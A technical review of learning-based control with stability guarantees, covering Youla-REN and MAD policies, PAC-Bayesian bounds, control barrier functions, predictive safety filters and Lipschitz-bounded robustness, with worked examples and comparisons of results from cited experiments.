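A fair test of the guarantee gives learners with and without it the same base controller and model. *Youla-REN* (Wang and Manchester, 2021) came closest to this. All its policies used the same Youla structure and differed only in the network that served as Q, which was a REN with a proven Lipschitz bound, an LSTM, or a simple recurrent network with ReLU or tanh activations. Each network had about 255,000 parameters. The plant was a linearised cart-pole with an unknown pole mass between 0.2 and 2 kg, and training runs lasted 60 steps, or 3 seconds.

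The search with the ReLU network found an unstable policy. The LSTM and the tanh network gave stable responses, but for the first 100 epochs their cost was well above the base controller's. After training, their costs were 7.7 and 9.3 per cent, respectively, above that of an LQR controller designed for the true mass. (Wang and Manchester give the second figure for the ReLU network, apparently by mistake.) The REN's cost was within 0.55 per cent of the LQR controller's after 250 epochs. On conditions outside the training distribution, the gaps grew to 16 per cent for the LSTM and 13 per cent for the tanh network.

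This is the best evidence that the guarantee itself helps, since the base controller and model can't explain the difference. However, it comes from only one linear plant, and the figures don't include a spread over seeds. The networks also differ in more than the guarantee, so a cleaner test would train the same REN with and without its bound. The LSTM and the tanh network also have a weak guarantee of their own. Their internal states are bounded, so their corrections are too, and a bounded correction can't make a linear plant diverge under a stabilising base controller.

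*Learning Over Contracting and Lipschitz Closed-Loops for Partially-Observed Nonlinear Systems (Extended Version)* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2023) reported a less favourable result. It simulated a magnet that holds a steel ball in the air, and a rotating arm that has to swing up and balance a pendulum. It compared a REN that received innovations with an LSTM that received measurements, both on the same base controller. Training runs lasted 100 steps, with six seeds.

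The REN and the LSTM performed about equally well, with the REN reaching a lower cost on the magnet and the LSTM a slightly lower one on the pendulum. The best policies matched nonlinear model predictive control. Networks without a base controller needed many more epochs and still did worse than the base controller alone, so on these two tasks the base controller mattered far more than the stability guarantee.

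The theory fits the pendulum task poorly. The theorem requires every function to be Lipschitz continuous, but the task's base controller switches from swinging the pendulum up to balancing it once it is 30 degrees from the vertical, and this switch probably makes the command jump. The study also found that a tighter Lipschitz bound on the REN led to a higher final cost, although it made the closed loop more robust to adversarial measurement errors.

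These are the comparisons between learned policies:

| Plant | State variables | What only the guaranteed policy had | Result for the guaranteed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state LQG plant (Barbara and colleagues, 2025) | 2 | Innovations as network input | Much lower cost |
| Magnetic suspension (Barbara and colleagues, 2023) | 3 | Innovations as network input | Lower cost |
| Rotary-arm pendulum (Barbara and colleagues, 2023) | 4 | Innovations as network input | Slightly higher cost |
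| Cart-pendulum with obstacles (Furieri) | 4 | Plant model | Faster, with a final loss comparable to the LSTM's |
| Linearised cart-pole (Wang and Manchester) | 4 | No extra knowledge of the plant | Lower cost |
| Drone, training only (Pries and Ryll) | 13 | Base controller and model | Faster, without figures |

Access to the innovations is an advantage, as the uncertain cart-pole results showed, even though a recurrent network could in principle compute them from past measurements and commands.

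The plants in these experiments are small, even by the standards of control engineering. A model, a base controller and an observer are fairly easy to obtain for a cart-pole, but not for a legged robot with dozens of state variables and changing ground contacts. None of these experiments shows whether the advantage would persist on such a robot if the model or observer were poor.

### Costs under disturbances not seen in training

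A stabilising policy can still overfit, meaning that it does well on the disturbances in its training data and worse on new ones. Boroujeni, Galimberti and colleagues (2024), in *A PAC-Bayesian Framework for Optimal Control with Stability Guarantees*, bound the difference. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Before collecting data, the engineer chooses a prior, a probability distribution over controller parameters θ. The training data turn it into a second distribution, the posterior, which favours controllers with low training cost. The learner then draws one controller from the posterior. With probability at least 1 − δ, that controller satisfies

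L(θ) ≤ L̂(θ) + (1/λ)[ln(p₁(θ)/p₀(θ)) + ln(1/δ)] + λC²/(8s)

Here L is the expected cost under new disturbances, and L̂ is the average cost over s recorded disturbance sequences. The prior and posterior have densities p₀ and p₁, C is the largest possible cost, and λ is a positive number chosen in advance. The bound is loose when the chosen controller is much more probable under the posterior than under the prior, or when s is small.

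With the value of λ that Boroujeni and colleagues recommend, the terms that depend only on δ and s add up to

C √(ln(1/δ)/(2s))

For 30 sequences and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.2 on a cost scale from 0 to 1. Reducing it to 0.02 would take 3,000 sequences.

The bound holds only if new disturbances come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, so it wouldn't cover a drone trained in light wind and then flown in a storm. The cost must also have an upper limit. Quadratic costs have none, so Boroujeni and colleagues pass them through a tanh function that levels off at C, which means a disastrous run counts for little more than a bad one.

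The bound would hold for unstable controllers too. It covers the average cost over a fixed number of steps, while the stabilising parameterisation covers the system's behaviour after that. The parameterisation also makes it reasonable to draw a controller at random, because every controller in the distribution stabilises the plant if the model is exact.

Boroujeni and colleagues tested their method on two simulated robots, with eight state variables in total, that had to pass through a narrow corridor. They trained one stabilising controller by ordinary cost minimisation and another with their method, both on the same 30 sequences of 100 steps. On 500 new sequences, the ordinary controller's average cost rose from 21.8 in training to 23.1, while the other controller's rose from 21.9 to 22.3. The robots never collided in training, but they collided in 5.8 per cent of the new runs with the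 ordinary controller and in 5.0 per cent with the other. That difference of four runs is too small to be evidence that the method prevents collisions.

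## Is a stable closed loop a safe one?

A stable closed loop is not necessarily safe. In control engineering, safety means that the state never enters a forbidden region, while asymptotic stability means only that the state eventually comes to rest where it should. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the distinction to computer science, where Leslie Lamport introduced a notion of safety in 1977. Safety requires that bad things don't happen, whereas asymptotic stability is a liveness property, which requires that good things eventually happen.

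Barbara and colleagues point out that searching only among stabilising controllers makes stability independent of the cost, the training data and the optimisation algorithm, so a poor choice of any of these can't make the closed loop diverge. But the state can still stray far without diverging, because the constants that bound it in the definitions of contraction and finite-gain stability need only be finite.

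### A stable system with a large transient

Take a closed loop with two state variables and no disturbance:

x(t+1) = A x(t), where A has rows (0.9, 10) and (0, 0.9)

Both eigenvalues are 0.9, so the system is asymptotically stable and contracting. Starting from (0, 1), the second coordinate shrinks by 10 per cent per step, but each step also adds ten times its value to the first coordinate, which follows

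x₁(t) = 10t × 0.9^(t−1)

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 10 | 20 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 10 | 18 | 24.3 | 32.8 | 38.7 | 38.7 | 27.0 | 19.9 | 2.9 |

If a wall stands at x₁ = 20, the system hits it at step 3. The contraction bound allows this because its constant C can be large. With ρ = 0.95, this system needs a C of about 76.

Disturbances can do more damage. A steady disturbance of only 0.1 on the second coordinate eventually moves the first to 100, even though the system is stable. But the system is linear, so a smaller initial state produces a proportionally smaller peak. Without disturbances, a start at (0, 0.5) peaks at 19.4 and never reaches the wall.

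### Obstacles, limits and wrong targets

Definitions of stability don't include obstacles, so a controller can bring a robot to its target from every starting point and still drive it through a wall on the way. In the corridor task, the stabilising base controller lets the robots collide. A stability proof that ignores motor limits may also rely on commands that the motor can't produce.

A local guarantee also does not specify which starting states it covers. *Constrained Performance Boosting Control for Nonlinear Systems* notes that good estimates of the region of attraction are hard to obtain for nonlinear plants. Cautious estimates may severely restrict the policies a learner can use.

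Even a perfect global guarantee doesn't help if the target is wrong. On the one-state plant, the command u = −0.7x + 0.5r gives

x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + 0.5 r

so the state settles at the target r. If someone enters 30 instead of 3, the state goes to 30, halving the remaining distance at every step. The stable controller reaches the wrong place just as reliably as the right one. A badly weighted cost can have the same effect, since the learner may find a stabilising controller that does very well on the cost and badly on what the engineer wanted.

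### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function turns a permitted region into a condition on every command. The engineer chooses a function h that is positive inside the region, zero on its edge and negative outside. For a continuous-time plant, the command must satisfy

ḣ ≥ −α(h)

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. At the edge, h may not fall, so the state can't leave. Inside the region, h may fall, but only slowly near the edge. Ames and colleagues show that any Lipschitz controller that meets this condition keeps the state in the region, provided that the slope of h is not zero on the edge. If noise or model error pushes the state out, the same condition brings it back.

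Schoellig and colleagues give the version for discrete time:

h(next state) − h(current state) ≥ −α(h(current state))

Suppose the state of the one-state plant must never exceed 2, and let h = 2 − x and α(h) = 0.5h. Each step may then use up at most half the remaining distance to the limit, which requires

u ≤ 1 − 0.7x

At x = 1, this permits any command up to 0.3, which would take the state to 1.5. The Lyapunov wrapper described earlier required a command between −2.1 and −0.3 here, because it made the state shrink at every step. A barrier function lets the state move freely inside the region, even towards its edge.

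A safety filter changes the policy's command as little as possible to meet the condition. If the policy outputs 0 at x = 1.9, the filter applies −0.33 instead. For continuous-time plants of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, this is a small quadratic program that a computer can solve quickly at every step. If the disturbance can reach 0.1, the filter must lower its upper limit on u by 0.1.

Safety doesn't imply stability either. The gain k = 0.1 does not stabilise the plant. With the filter and a start at x = 1, the state grows until the filter intervenes at about 1.8, then approaches the limit of 2 without crossing it or returning to zero. Ames and colleagues describe adding a Lyapunov condition to the optimisation. This condition can conflict with the safety condition, for example when an obstacle blocks the direct route to the target, and the engineer then has to decide which one to relax.

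Finding h is usually the hard part, because every state in the region must have an available command that satisfies the condition. If the input's magnitude can't exceed 1, the region x ≤ 6 doesn't qualify, because holding the state at 6 takes a command of −1.2. Schoellig and colleagues compare barrier functions with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which approximates the largest safe region on a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A barrier function takes less computation to obtain, but it generally covers only part of that region and is still difficult to construct for nonlinear plants.

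### Filters that plan ahead

A predictive safety filter avoids having to describe a large safe region in advance. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) is the original paper on the method. At every step, the filter:

1. takes the command that the policy proposes
2. searches for a plan that starts as close as possible to this command, respects all limits and ends in a small region where a known controller is safe indefinitely
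3. applies the first command of the plan.

If a plan starting with the proposed command exists, the filter passes the command on unchanged. With an exact model and no disturbances, a successful plan at one step ensures that there is one at the next, because the filter can follow the rest of the old plan and then use the known controller.

The system with the large transient shows why planning helps. Suppose a command u, limited to 4 in either direction, is added to the first coordinate, and the policy always proposes 0. A filter that checks only the next state does nothing until step 2, when the state is (18, 0.81). The first coordinate would then go to 24.3, and full braking (u = −4) can only reduce this to 20.3, which is still over the limit of 20. A predictive filter predicts at step 1 that braking from step 2 would be too late, so it applies u = −2.7 immediately. After three more steps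 of full braking, the first coordinate reaches 20 without crossing it.

This timing leaves no margin. If a disturbance adds just 0.1 to the first coordinate at step 2, no permitted plan keeps that coordinate at or below 20. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) addresses this kind of failure, where a small deviation from the model leaves the filter without a plan. It adds a second optimisation problem that penalises violations of the limits instead of forbidding them, so a solution always exists. That solution steers the plant back to states from which the original filter works. Other versions of the filter tighten the limits in advance to leave room for disturbances.

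Planning requires more computation while the plant runs. For a linear plant with linear limits, the filter solves a quadratic program at every step, but a nonlinear plant usually requires solving a harder, nonconvex problem. Training a neural network to imitate a predictive controller can avoid this computation. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) treats the network's error as a disturbance. If the network's command is off by at most ε, and a change in the command changes the next state by at most L times as much, the disturbance is at most Lε. If the predictive controller has margins for a disturbance of this size, its guarantee can still hold when the network replaces it.

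### Teaching a stabilising policy to respect limits

Constrained performance boosting handles the limits during training, so it needs no filter afterwards. As in the unconstrained version, the policy is a REN that reacts to reconstructed disturbances on a stable or pre-stabilised plant. The limits must form convex sets, such as a range for each speed or voltage.

For every simulated training run, the method keeps a copy of the states and commands and repeats three steps:

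1. Gradient descent adjusts the REN to lower the cost and bring the simulated runs closer to their copies, shifted by a correction.
2. A projection moves each copy to the nearest values within the limits.
3. The correction grows by the difference that remains between the run and its copy.

Suppose the speed limit is 0.5 and a run reaches 0.7. The copy becomes 0.5 and the correction 0.2, so the next round pulls the speed towards 0.3. If the speed falls only to 0.6, the correction grows to 0.3 and the next round aims for 0.2. The pull therefore gets stronger while the violation lasts. This procedure is a version of the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), a standard optimisation algorithm.

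The method guarantees only stability. Stability holds after every update, even if training stops early, because the projection changes the copies, not the form of the policy. The simulated runs stay within the limits only if the differences between the runs and their copies shrink to zero, which the researchers have not proved. Even then, the result would cover only the sampled disturbances over a finite number of steps.

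The main test was a simulated robot that had to travel from near (2, 2) to the origin, past a round obstacle, with a speed limit of 0.5 metres per second in each direction. The researchers trained on 8 scenarios and tested on 50. For comparison, they trained the same REN for the same number of epochs with a penalty for breaking the speed limit, and varied the penalty's weight:

| Training method | Control cost | Obstacle penalty | Speed violation |
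|---|---|---|---|
| ADMM | 469.8 | 53.9 | 0.39 |
| Penalty weight 1 | 241.8 | 8.6 | 1,218.3 |
| Weight 10 | 252.8 | 6.0 | 902.8 |
| Weight 100 | 376.6 | 77.7 | 18.93 |
| Weight 1,000 | 413.9 | 21.8 | 5.56 |
| Weight 10,000 | 456.9 | 15.4 | 5.20 |
| Weight 100,000 | 486.6 | 79.8 | 2.99 |
| Weight 1,000,000 | 512.0 | 351.9 | 0.75 |

The violation is the sum of the squared excess speeds over all 50 tests. ADMM's violation of 0.39 is equivalent to exceeding the limit by about 0.09 metres per second for one step in every run. This is the lowest violation in the table, but no policy could guarantee zero because the simulated disturbances are Gaussian and therefore unbounded.

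Compared with a penalty weight of 10,000, ADMM reduced the speed violation by a factor of 13 and increased control cost by only 3 per cent. But its obstacle penalty was 3.5 times as high, so the robot came closer to the obstacle or stayed near it for longer. The researchers' summary measure favours ADMM because it multiplies control cost by speed violation and omits the obstacle penalty. That penalty also fluctuates as the weight increases, so chance in training may explain part of the difference.

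The last row is a real case of a badly weighted cost. With a weight of 1,000,000 on the speed limit and 10 on avoiding the obstacle, the policy nearly kept to the speed limit, and this was the only setting whose tests were not free of collisions. The closed loop was still provably stable. (The paper also contains what is presumably a misprint in the obstacle penalty, which it gives as the squared distance to the obstacle's centre. A learner trained on that formula would be rewarded for moving towards the centre once it was close.)

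The second test was a simulated system of three water tanks with a pump. The pump's voltage adjustment had to stay within 0.5 volts and change by no more than 0.1 per step. The researchers started from the best policy trained with penalties and continued with ADMM. In 20 tests, this reduced the constraint penalty by about 20 per cent and improved the control cost by 0.27 per cent. The policy kept the voltage adjustment within its limit, but still changed it too quickly at the beginning of the runs.

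### When an adversary chooses the disturbance

An adversary could alter sensor readings slightly to make a controller perform as badly as possible. A Lipschitz bound limits how much this can change the response. With a bound of 5, any perturbation of size 0.1 changes the response by at most 0.5.

It matters which system has the bound. If it applies to a policy without memory, it limits only how much the command changes at that moment. The changed command then moves the plant, which affects the next measurement. On the one-state plant with u = −k(x + v), where v is a measurement error of at most 0.1, the policy's Lipschitz bound is k:

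| Gain k | Largest immediate change in command | Largest eventual change in state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 0.021 | 2.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 1.2 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The smoothest policy, with k = 0.21, lets the adversary move the state furthest, because it barely stabilises the plant. A bound below 0.2 would exclude every stabilising gain.

Experiments also show that a Lipschitz bound can make a policy more robust, but that too tight a bound hurts performance. In *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024) trained policies to swing up a simulated pendulum and keep it upright. The average reward was −153 without a bound and −157 with a bound of 4. Under an attack of size 0.11 on the measurements, or a delay of a tenth of a second, the unbounded policy failed to hold the pendulum upright, while the bounded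 policy succeeded. With a bound of 3, performance suffered, because the best policy for this task switches sharply between pushing left and pushing right, which a very smooth network can't do.

They also tested the video game Pong, where the policy sees only images. It is not a physical plant, but it resembles control from a camera. The highest possible score is 21, and the last column gives the average size of the smallest attack that made the policy lose:

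| Network | Lipschitz bound | Score without attack | Attack needed to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 20.1 | 19.5 |
| Spectral normalisation | 10 | −19.4 | loses without attack |
| Spectral normalisation | 100 | 14.8 | 21.3 |
| Sandwich layers | 5 | 17.5 | 183 |
| Sandwich layers | 10 | 19.5 | over 200 |
| Sandwich layers | 20 | 20.2 | 99.2 |
| Sandwich layers | 100 | 20.2 | 43.3 |

With Sandwich layers and a sensitivity bound of 10, the policy scored about half a point lower and withstood attacks ten times as large. Spectral normalisation, an older and widely used method, limits how much each layer can amplify its input and multiplies these limits to bound the whole network's sensitivity. The product is usually an overestimate. With a nominal bound of 10, the largest sensitivity found in the spectrally normalised networks was only 2.8, compared with 6.9 for Sandwich layers, so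 their policies were too smooth to play well. The attack sizes come from a search for harmful perturbations, and a better search might find smaller perturbations that also do harm.

In 2023, Barbara and colleagues applied the bound to the REN inside a stabilising controller in experiments on the magnet and the rotary-arm pendulum. They measured how large an attack had to be to move the ball 1 centimetre from its target on average, or the pendulum 30 degrees from the vertical. On the pendulum, both the base controller and the LSTM were highly sensitive to attack. Tightening the REN's bound did not always improve robustness. The tightest bound on the pendulum, 25, gave less robustness than some looser ones. The stability proof did not show which bound would work best.

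*Neural-ESO* (2026) later found a similar trade-off for unfamiliar conditions. In normal conditions, a bound of 1 on the learned component gave the lowest average tracking error, 0.37 centimetres. In conditions unlike the training data, a bound of 0.5 gave an error of 0.63 centimetres, compared with 1.53 for a bound of 1. Bounds of 0.2 and 2 were worse in both conditions. These tests did not involve an adversary.

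*Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) bounds the worst loss of performance under perturbed observations in terms of the policy's Lipschitz constant. It notes that the bound is conservative, so a policy with a large constant may still be robust. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) also notes that a global bound can be loose compared with a policy's true sensitivity.

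The main alternative is adversarial training, which exposes the learner to attacks while it learns. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) notes that researchers have since devised attacks that adapt to such defences, and argues for certified lower bounds on performance instead. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) says that earlier work on humanoid robots used Lipschitz constraints mainly to reduce oscillating motion, not to resist attacks.

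### When stability is enough

Stability is enough to guarantee safety when its constants are known and the largest possible excursion stays within the limits. On the one-state plant with k = 0.7 and disturbances of at most 0.1, the next state is at most 1.1 in size whenever the current one is at most 2, so a state that starts within a limit of 2 stays there without a filter.

Stability can also be enough when violations are minor and reversible. A pump that changes speed slightly too fast may only wear out sooner, so penalising such changes during training may be enough. Schoellig and colleagues describe another common choice in reinforcement learning, limiting the expected total of violations. This suits wear and energy use but not rare disasters, because a limit of 0.01 expected collisions per run permits a policy that crashes once in every hundred runs.

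A machine needs a guarantee against violating its limits when a single violation could injure someone, destroy the machine or leave it in a state from which no command can recover it. If the learner trains on hardware, the guarantee has to hold for every policy it tries. Constrained performance boosting doesn't provide this, because its policies may break the limits throughout training, so such a machine would need a filter or an equivalent safeguard from the first run. The filter only keeps the machine within the region the engineer specified, so it will let a robot drive into an obstacle that the specification omits.

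## Which behaviours can the learner no longer reach?

Restricting the search to stabilising controllers rules out every behaviour that is unstable by the chosen definition, including some that an engineer might want. It can also rule out stable behaviours by accident, if the learner's network can't represent them or if the restricted form makes them too hard to learn.

### Oscillation and a choice of destination

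Take the one-state plant without disturbance, and the policy

u = −1.2x − sign(x)

where sign(x) is −1 for negative x and 1 otherwise. The first term cancels the plant's growth and the second throws the state to the other side of zero, so the state swings between 1 and −1 for ever. That would be useful for a machine that shakes a sieve. But the state never comes to rest, so the closed loop isn't asymptotically stable. It has no finite gain either, since the sum of x² grows with the length of the run while the disturbance stays at zero. Nor does it contract, because a run that starts at 1 and a run that starts at −1 are always on opposite sides.

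Changing the sign of the second term gives u = −1.2x + sign(x). Positive states then go to 1 and stay there, and negative states go to −1. A robot that drives to the nearer of two charging docks behaves like this. Global contraction excludes this behaviour because it requires all runs with the same inputs to converge to each other.

Contraction also limits obstacle avoidance. If the same contracting controller runs in continuous time from every point on a closed ring around an obstacle, neighbouring starts lead to neighbouring positions at every later moment, so the ring stays closed as it shrinks to the target. When the target lies outside the obstacle, the ring must sweep across the obstacle to reach it, so at least one run hits the obstacle. This holds for any controller that always reaches the target and whose motion depends continuously on the start. To reach the target from every start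 without a collision, a controller must switch abruptly between passing left and passing right of the obstacle as the start varies.

Some exclusions barely limit the learner. For the plant ẋ = x³ + u, the policy u = −2x³ gives ẋ = −x³, under which the state returns to zero from every starting point, but more and more slowly. From x = 1, it takes about 50 time units to reach 0.1. The convergence isn't exponential, so the policy lies outside the set Furieri characterises, but adding −0.01x to the command brings it inside.

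### Restoring some of these behaviours

The learner can recover both the oscillation and the choice of dock if Q receives known signals from outside the loop, as Wang et al. and Barbara et al. allow.

With the earlier tracking command for the one-state plant, u = −0.7x + 0.5r, a target r that alternates between 3 and −3 makes the state settle into alternating between 1 and −1 from any start. More generally, a contracting loop with a periodic input converges to a motion with the same period. This is because a run and a copy of it shifted by one period receive the same inputs, so contraction makes them converge to each other.

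A push that carries the self-driven oscillation across zero permanently shifts its timing, whereas the clocked oscillation returns to the timing of its clock. Returning to the clock suits a production line, but a walking robot that stumbles may do better to continue from wherever its foot has landed. The relevant notion in control theory is orbital stability, in which trajectories converge to a cycle but may keep different timing. The theorems of Wang, Barbara, Furieri and their colleagues don't provide a way to search over controllers with that property.

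Even a perfectly regular walking gait can violate the contraction inequality, because a foot's velocity jumps when it hits the ground. If two runs of the same gait differ in timing by a hundredth of a second, their velocities differ by the whole jump during that interval, however close they were before.

A program can restore the choice of dock by picking r from the starting position and keeping it fixed for the run. Recomputing r from the current state adds a feedback loop that the theorem doesn't cover. With r = −5x, for example, the state doubles in size at every step. The constraint doesn't in itself rule out tracking a moving target. LC-SAC had a lower return on quadrotor tracking because of a penalty, not because tracking was excluded.

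A weaker stability notion can also make room. Furieri's guarantee is local, which leaves the behaviour far from the equilibrium open. For the plant ẋ = x³ + u, consider

u = −2x + 3x² − 2x³

The closed loop is ẋ = −x(x − 1)(x − 2). Trajectories starting below 1 converge to 0, and those starting above 1 converge to 2. The policy still belongs to Furieri's set because it stabilises 0 exponentially. The guarantee does not cover the equilibrium at 2, so an engineer would have to verify it separately.

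ℓp-stability with p = ∞ requires only that bounded disturbances produce bounded states and commands. Both sign policies satisfy this, since the next state never exceeds 1 plus the size of the disturbance. With p = 2 neither does. The choice of p, which looks like a technical detail, therefore decides whether permanent oscillation is in the search. The price of p = ∞ is that an unwanted oscillation passes as stable too.

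### What a network family can represent

The theorems that cover every stabilising controller let Q be any stable system, but a learner trains a network of finite size. In principle, this restriction loses little when Q is contracting and Lipschitz, because recurrent equilibrium networks (RENs) can approximate any such system for bounded inputs, as Wang and colleagues proved.

Their proof rests on forgetting. A contracting system loses the influence of old inputs at an exponential rate, so a window of recent inputs nearly determines its output. A static network can turn the window into the output, and a large enough REN can contain both. The length of the window depends on how slowly Q forgets. For the recursion

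ũ(t) = λ ũ(t−1) + ỹ(t)

keeping only the last N inputs causes an error of at most λᴺ times the largest possible output. An error of 1 per cent needs 7 inputs for λ = 0.5 and 90 for λ = 0.95. A REN can represent this particular recursion exactly with a single internal state, so windows are not always the efficient choice. The theorem doesn't give the size of network required, and it doesn't show that gradient descent will find the right weights.

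ℓp-stable operators are a much wider class. Suppose M normally responds to a disturbance w with −0.2w, but responds with −0.5w for the rest of the run once it has seen a disturbance larger than 1. The response is never more than half the disturbance, so M is ℓp-stable for every p. But it isn't contracting, because its memory of the large disturbance never fades. A contracting network can only approximate such a memory for a limited time. A linear mode with λ = 0.999 has lost half its content after about 690 steps. A machine that should change its behaviour permanently after detecting damage would need to store that fact elsewhere and supply it to Q as a known input.

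The learner also cannot reproduce abrupt responses if it uses a continuous network. Suppose M does not respond to disturbances up to 0.1 and cancels half of any larger one. Its output jumps by 0.05 at the threshold, so any continuous network, however large, differs from M by at least 0.025 somewhere near the jump.

In the MAD paper, Furieri and colleagues note that no known family of function approximators represents all ℓp-stable operators and only those as the number of parameters grows. They also note that no results establish how much of the class a given finite family covers. The stability guarantee still holds because every M in the family is ℓp-stable, but the learner may be unable to reach some stabilising controllers, possibly including the best one.

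### When a simple law is hard to learn

A network may be able to represent a good controller and still not find it in training. Furieri and colleagues give the example of the simple feedback law u = Kx. A plain policy network receives x and only has to learn K, but a disturbance-feedback policy has to infer the current state from past disturbances.

Take the stable plant x(t+1) = 0.5|x(t)| + u(t) + w(t) with the law u = −0.3x. To reproduce it, M has to compute

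z(t) = 0.5|z(t−1)| − 0.3z(t−1) + w(t−1)

and output −0.3z(t). That is a full simulation of the closed loop. After a disturbance of 1, the commands are −0.3, −0.06 and −0.012. After a disturbance of −1, they are 0.3, −0.24 and −0.048. The second sequence is not the first with its signs reversed, so even this one-parameter law requires a nonlinear memory.

The need for memory is a drawback of the restriction. By a standard result in dynamic programming, when the controller measures the whole state, some rule without memory, u = μ(x), does as well as any other, given a discounted cost and some regularity conditions. Memory also complicates training. The usual policy gradient formulas assume that the current state determines the command, so a learner with a recurrent policy has to add the policy's memory to the state.

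Furieri and colleagues also expect a disturbance-feedback policy to generalise less well than a plain network. A plain network that has learned to turn left in front of a wall will do so however it got there. A disturbance-feedback policy has instead learned a response to a sequence of disturbances. The starting state counts as the first disturbance, so a new starting state gives the policy an unfamiliar sequence.

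### Separating magnitude from direction

The magnitude-and-direction (MAD) policies that can do without a model also address this difficulty, because their direction network sees the state. For a plant that is ℓp-stable, by itself or under a base controller, their general form is

u(t) = |M(w)(t) + a(t)| · D(x(0), …, x(t))

M must be ℓp-stable and a must belong to ℓp. D may also use past states, provided its size never exceeds 1. For finite p, a signal belongs to ℓp if the sum of the pth powers of its magnitudes is finite, so it must decay to zero.

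Since D never exceeds 1, u(t) never exceeds M(w)(t) + a(t). Both M(w) and a are in ℓp whenever w is, so their sum is too, and so is u. The plant maps disturbances and commands in ℓp to states in ℓp, which proves the required stability.

The proof restricts only the size of D. On the plant x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t), let D = sign(x), which always pushes the state away from zero, and let the magnitude be 0.8ᵗ. Starting from x = 1, the state rises to 1.55 and then falls, dropping below 0.01 by step 30. A poor direction network can waste control effort and cause a large transient, but it can't prevent the state from returning to rest.

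Conversely, MAD policies include every disturbance-feedback policy, because setting a to zero and D to M(w) divided by its size gives u = M(w). If M may be any ℓp-stable operator and the model is exact, MAD policies are therefore exactly the ℓp-stabilising policies. They are meant to make more of the permitted behaviours reachable when M comes from a limited family, but they restore none of the behaviours that the definition excludes. If the model is wrong, the small-gain limit on M still applies.

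This inclusion may not carry over to the policies that Furieri and colleagues trained. D needs past states and the model to recover a disturbance-feedback policy, but their direction network takes only the current state as input. The same state can follow a disturbance of 0.1 or −0.1, and the policy u = −w would have to push in opposite directions in the two cases. The trained networks therefore lose some behaviours as well as gaining others.

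### Two vehicles in a corridor

The corridor test of MAD policies used two vehicles, each modelled as a point mass with nonlinear drag. Furieri and colleagues trained every policy with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a standard algorithm that also learns to estimate future cost. The MAD policy and the disturbance-feedback policy had about 1,900 parameters each, and a plain network without memory had about 450.

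In training, the vehicles started on opposite sides and had to cross over. The generalisation test swapped their starting positions, so their paths no longer crossed. From these new positions, the MAD policy and its model-free version both did much better than disturbance feedback.

This supports the claim that access to the state helps generalisation, since disturbance feedback had the same number of parameters and the same model. How much it helps is harder to judge because the main curves show the best performance each policy had reached so far. They therefore hide later setbacks and, on the swapped task, reflect whichever episode happened to suit the test. The swapped task is also arguably easier than the original, because vehicles whose paths don't cross have fewer ways to collide.

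The plain network matched the MAD policy with about a quarter of the parameters. The extra computation is trivial at this size, but the result suggests that the restriction made the policy more complicated without making it better at the task. The MAD policy's advantage is its stability guarantee.

### From five agents to ten

*Distributed Control of Network Systems* (Cao and Furieri, 2025) extends MAD policies to groups of agents that exchange information only with their neighbours. It uses graph neural networks, in which every agent applies the same weights to its neighbours' messages, so a policy trained on a small group also runs on a larger one.

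One graph network processes the reconstructed disturbances and feeds linear recurrent units, which produce the magnitude. Another processes the states and outputs a probability distribution. The policy samples the direction from this distribution and limits its size to at most 1. The proof is the same as for a single machine. If the graph network for the disturbances has a finite gain, so does the mapping from disturbances to magnitude, and the random direction can't increase the magnitude because its size is at most 1.

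The agents had to reach individual goals without colliding with one another or with obstacles. Cao and Furieri trained on five agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update changes the policy. They then tested groups of five, seven and ten. They also removed parts of the method one at a time. The critic in the last row is the network that estimates future reward during training. Dividing the team's reward by the number of agents gives:

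| Policy | 5 agents | 7 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 54.8 | 53.0 | 50.3 |
| No magnitude term or base controller | 40.7 | 38.2 | 35.2 |
| One standard direction network for the whole group | 33.7 | cannot run | cannot run |
| Standard network as critic | 30.0 | 27.3 | 24.6 |

When the number of agents increased from five to ten, the reward per agent fell by 8 per cent with the full method and by 14 per cent without the guarantee. The policy without the guarantee (second row) also lacked the base controller, so this comparison doesn't isolate the guarantee's effect. The policy in the last row had the guarantee but earned the lowest reward, so a critic that suits the problem mattered at least as much as the guarantee.

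Even before training, the full method brought the group to its equilibrium, while the policy without the guarantee was unstable. After training, that policy kept the agents oscillating around their goals. The restriction excludes this oscillation, which was undesirable in this case.

Cao and Furieri also bound how far the trajectories can move if the communication links or the network weights change. The bound is loose, and it isn't zero even when nothing changes, because the directions are random. The proof also treats the plant's gain as a Lipschitz bound, which is stronger than what the theorem assumes. The stability result doesn't depend on this step.

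### When the magnitude fades

In the model-free form, |a(t)| D(x(t)), the direction network D still receives the effect of every later disturbance through x(t), but |a(t)| shrinks over time, so the policy can respond less and less strongly.

Suppose a(t) = 0.95ᵗ, on the one-state plant with its base gain of 0.7, so that x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t) + w(t). A disturbance moves the state from 0 to 1. A command of −0.5 would bring it back to zero at the next step:

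| Step at which the state reaches 1 | 0 | 13 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest available command | 1 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.006 |
| Smallest possible next state | 0 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.49 |

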